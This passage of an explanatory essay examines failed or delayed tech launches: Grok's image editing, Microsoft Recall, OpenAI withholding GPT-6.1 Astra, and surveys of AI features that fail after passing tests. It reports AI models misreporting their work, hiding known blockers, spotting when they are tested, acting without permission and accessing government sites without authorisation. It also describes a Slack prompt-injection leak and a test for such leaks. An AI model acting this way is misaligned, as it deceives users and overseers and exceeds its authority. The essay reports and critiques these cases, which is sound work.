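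On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation and editing through Grok to paying subscribers, which limited who could misuse the feature but did not forbid the misuse. A few days later, X announced that Grok would no longer let any user edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, a limit that a team could have written before launch.

The European Commission and Ofcom both opened investigations in January. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them, and had not reached a decision by 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle published her article. There are also lawsuits, and Vergnolle cites an accusation that xAI trained Grok on child abuse material and a complaint that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails", neither of which is a court finding.

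The Commission has already fined X once under the Digital Services Act, over issues unrelated to Grok. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the €120 million fine came in late 2025, after a two-year investigation, partly because X's blue checkmarks could expose users to scams. X is now asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the US Justice Department applied in September to support X. If the Grok case moves at the same pace, X won't know until 2028 whether regulators consider its assessment adequate, and a court challenge could take longer still.

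### Microsoft Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that takes a picture of the user's screen every few seconds so that the user can search for things they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 for a new range of PCs that would go on sale on 18 June. Recall would be on by default.

Microsoft knew that Recall's screenshots would contain secrets, and warned that the feature would not hide passwords or account numbers. Its main assurance was that the screenshots would never leave the user's computer. Earlier that month, chief executive Satya Nadella had told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority.

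Microsoft did not explain in its announcements what its reviewers tested or how the first design passed. The company had also skipped its usual trial with Windows Insiders, the volunteers who use early versions of Windows. Security researchers obtained Recall anyway and found that it kept text from its screenshots in an ordinary database that was unencrypted while the user was logged in. Malware on the computer could copy a record of what the user had recently read or typed. One researcher published a tool that extracted the data, and the UK's privacy regulator began asking Microsoft questions.

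On 7 June, Microsoft said Recall would be off by default, encrypt its database, and check the user's identity before showing anything. On 13 June, five days before the PCs went on sale, it removed Recall from the launch and said Windows Insiders would try it first.

In the redesign, Microsoft moved the sensitive processing into a protected part of the computer, added a filter for passwords and card numbers, and let users remove Recall completely. Insiders received the new version in November 2024, and the general release followed in April 2025, ten months late.

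A STRIDE analysis would have quickly revealed this flaw, because an unprotected store of everything the user sees is a clear case of information disclosure. The researchers found and publicized it in only about two weeks. Microsoft could have asked some of them to review the design before the announcement and avoided having to back down publicly.

The new design protects the owner of the computer better than it protects other people. If Anna sends the user a private message, Recall can keep a picture of it without her consent. In May 2025, the messaging app Signal began blocking Recall by default from capturing its Windows app. Microsoft's own impact assessment form is where it asks teams to list everyone a feature could affect, and a review that did so should have included people who send messages to Recall users.

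### The model OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so its faults would have affected both products. News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the release or postponed it. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was dropping the model and would work on the safety of future ones. Zeff's account fits what happened next, because the model OpenAI released in November was GPT-6.2.

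OpenAI had good reason to check whether the new model respected limits. Its agents had exceeded their instructions several times that year, and some had accessed government websites without authorisation. The company also had a baseline for these behaviours, which it had lacked for sycophancy in 2025. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes tests of whether the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, obeyed restrictions and whether it deceived users. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope.

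Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It had also become more likely to proceed with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The combination would be especially bad in the email assistant, which might send a message without approval and then tell the user that it hadn't.

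The concerns came from researchers during internal testing, but neither report identifies who had the authority to stop the release. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but didn't say what the bar was. Outside pressure may have made the decision easier. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, and the announcement came a day before AI executives were due at the White House. Stopping the release still meant giving up a lot, because the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

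Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision to halt the rollout. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate it, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process.

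Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra as a replacement for GPT-6 Astra, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section headed "Blocker Deception".

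OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly for being dishonest about its work, then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra at a closely related kind of honesty. These decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2 could be much more honest than GPT-6.1 was, and failing to mention an obstacle is usually less serious than falsely reporting what the model did. But outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores and OpenAI's threshold to tell whether GPT-6.2 met the original standard or OpenAI had changed it. Mowshowitz is pessimistic, partly because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good scores less reassuring.

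The halt is partial evidence that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise. Deception was among the behaviours the company said could block a launch, and it helped block this one. In 2025, OpenAI mostly used its deception evaluations to track progress. But the promise also covered launches where the measurements look good and only the testers are worried. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on the tests, so its case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a good score and a tester's judgement conflicted again.

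### Other releases that companies delayed or narrowed

That summer, a small first group of users revealed a different problem that pre-release tests had missed. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI had let some of its own staff use a model that could work on a task for a long time. The model's persistence helped with mathematics but also gave it more chances to do things that users had not authorised. OpenAI stopped the trial, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and restored limited access in July 2026. This is how a staged release should work, though the trial involved another model and only OpenAI's staff were using it.

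OpenAI has also held back *adult mode*, a feature that would have let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. The company first planned to release it in December 2025, then in early 2026. Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ on Hold Indefinitely* reports that OpenAI then postponed it without setting a new date. A spokesperson cited unresolved safety and compliance concerns, including the need to keep explicit material away from minors. The safeguard depended on predicting users' ages, and adults were already complaining that the system had mistaken them for children. Safety was only part of the reason, since OpenAI also said that work on its core products took priority.

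Some releases deserve a longer delay because the company can't reverse them. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) notes Sam Altman's point that nobody can take weights back after release. OpenAI could undo the flattering update in a day, but it could not have withdrawn a model from thousands of strangers' computers. It released the weights that August, after more testing.

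### How often reviews fail

Cases like these can show how a review failed. OpenAI had no test for the behaviour that went wrong, X's risk reports left out the feature, and Microsoft announced a design before outsiders had examined it. But these cases aren't evidence of how often reviews fail, because nobody knows how many launches went well or how many harms the reviewers prevented. If the email team discovers in its second week that the assistant can leak files through calendar invitations, the team fixes the calendar tool and newspapers don't report the flaw. GPT-6.1 Astra did become news, because it is hard to hide the cancellation of a flagship model.

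Hindsight also makes warnings look more reliable than they are. After a launch goes wrong, people remember the testers who felt uneasy. Testers probably feel uneasy before many successful launches too, but few people write about it. To find out how reliable these warnings are, a company would have to record every one before launch and later count how many were right.

Surveys could in principle supply the missing rate. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites several VentureBeat surveys from this year. In them, roughly 42% to 52% of enterprises that test AI before deployment had released an agent or a language-model feature in the past 12 months that passed its tests and later failed. However, the surveys don't all measure the same thing.

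| Survey in 2026 | What companies reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| June | They released something that passed internal tests and then caused a failure that affected customers | Half (a quarter more than once) |
| July | They released something that passed its tests and then failed customers | Just under half |
| October | Failures slipped past their tests, among companies that test | 42%, with about half of those reaching customers |

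In June, half the companies reported a failure that affected customers. In October, the comparable share was only about 21%, if "about half of those" refers to companies. Companies may have improved, but a difference in the questions seems a more likely explanation for such a large fall in four months. The 42% figure is not the share of companies whose customers were affected.

The sample is also small. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* reports 157 respondents to the June survey, all from companies with at least 100 employees. They chose to take part, so the article advises treating the results as "directional, not precise". People who recently had problems with an AI agent may be more likely than others to answer a survey about unreliable agents. Even with a random sample of 157, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. If the other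 surveys were of similar size, chance alone could explain the gap between 42% and 52%.

The surveys also count companies rather than features. Suppose a company releases 30 AI features in a year, and each one that passes its tests has a 2% chance of failing later. The company then has about a 45% chance of at least one failure, close to the survey results, even though about 98% of its features would work. A company that released one feature and saw it fail would count the same. A feature can also be counted as failed without harming anyone. A shopping assistant that quotes last week's price has failed a customer, but that is much less serious than Grok's failure.

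Kota takes the survey results as a sign that a company can complete a privacy checklist and still approve a system that breaks its privacy promises. That is true, but a survey about failures in general is weak evidence for it. Kota's example of Slack, the workplace chat service, is stronger evidence. In a controlled demonstration, researchers showed that text placed in a public channel could make Slack's AI assistant put a user's private information into a link. Slack fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it to access customers' data.

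Kota suggests a test for such flaws that would suit the email assistant. The team puts a made-up secret in a private file and an instruction in a document that anyone could have written, then asks a question likely to make the assistant read both. The assistant fails if the secret appears in an answer, a link or an outgoing message. The team repeats the test whenever it changes the model, the search system or the permissions.

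The surveys are more informative about how companies respond to failures. VentureBeat (2026) found that in June only one company in twenty fully trusted automated testing, yet two-thirds already let agents' changes go live based on automated tests alone or were working towards it. By July, the share with full trust had nearly tripled, while the share reporting failures had stayed the same. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* attributes most of the increase to companies that had not yet had a failure reach their customers.

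The same article reports that companies whose tests had missed failures were the most likely to remove people from the process. In October, the 24% of respondents who let agents change live systems without human review also reported far more failures that their tests had missed. Companies that automate the most may also release the most features, so this doesn't prove that removing the reviewers caused the failures. To separate the two explanations, VentureBeat would have to ask each company how many features it released as well as whether any failed.
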